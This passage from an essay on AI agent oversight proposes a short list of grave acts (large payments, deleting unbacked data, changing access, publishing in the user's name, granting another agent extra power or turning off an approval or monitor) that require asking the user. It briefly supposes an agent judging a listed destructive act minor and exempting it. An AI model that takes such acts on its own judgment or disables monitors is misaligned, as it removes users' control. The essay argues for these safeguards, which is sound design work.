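On this evidence, AI agents that can do serious damage should have a list, but a short one. The best candidates are acts that are usually grave, hard to reverse and easy for software to recognize:

- spending or transferring money above a limit, counted over a day as well as for each payment
- deleting data that has no backup
- changing who has access to an account or a file
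- publishing something, or sending a message with serious consequences, in the user's name
- giving another AI agent more power than the task needs, or turning off an approval or a monitor.

The fourth and fifth entries take some judgment to apply, so they are weaker than the others. A developer could make them more precise for a particular job, for instance by listing any message to a customer or any change to an AI agent's permissions.

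A standard should cover acts that aren't on the list, so that the AI agent also asks when an act is unusual for this user or would have serious effects she probably hasn't considered. The agent should be able to use this standard only to add to the list, not to exempt acts already on it. A French guardian can sometimes treat a listed act as minor, but he answers to a judge. An AI agent with the same freedom could decide that emptying a folder was minor. If a listed act is harmless, the user can authorize it in advance, within limits that software can check.

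The list can differ between agents. A programmer's AI agent may delete files routinely but never buy anything, while a shopping assistant may do the opposite. OpenAI's two layers are a sensible way to allow for this. But a business may weaken the layer it controls to make its product feel faster, so the most dangerous acts should stay in the layer OpenAI controls.

A fixed list is useful for now because a user can answer an unnecessary question about a $500 payment in a few seconds, while an agent that fails to ask could cost her $500. Someone who trusts the newest models might see the list as temporary, since the written policy reduced Astra's overall rate of unwanted outcomes only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. If that difference disappears with later models, developers can drop entries that no longer prevent anything.
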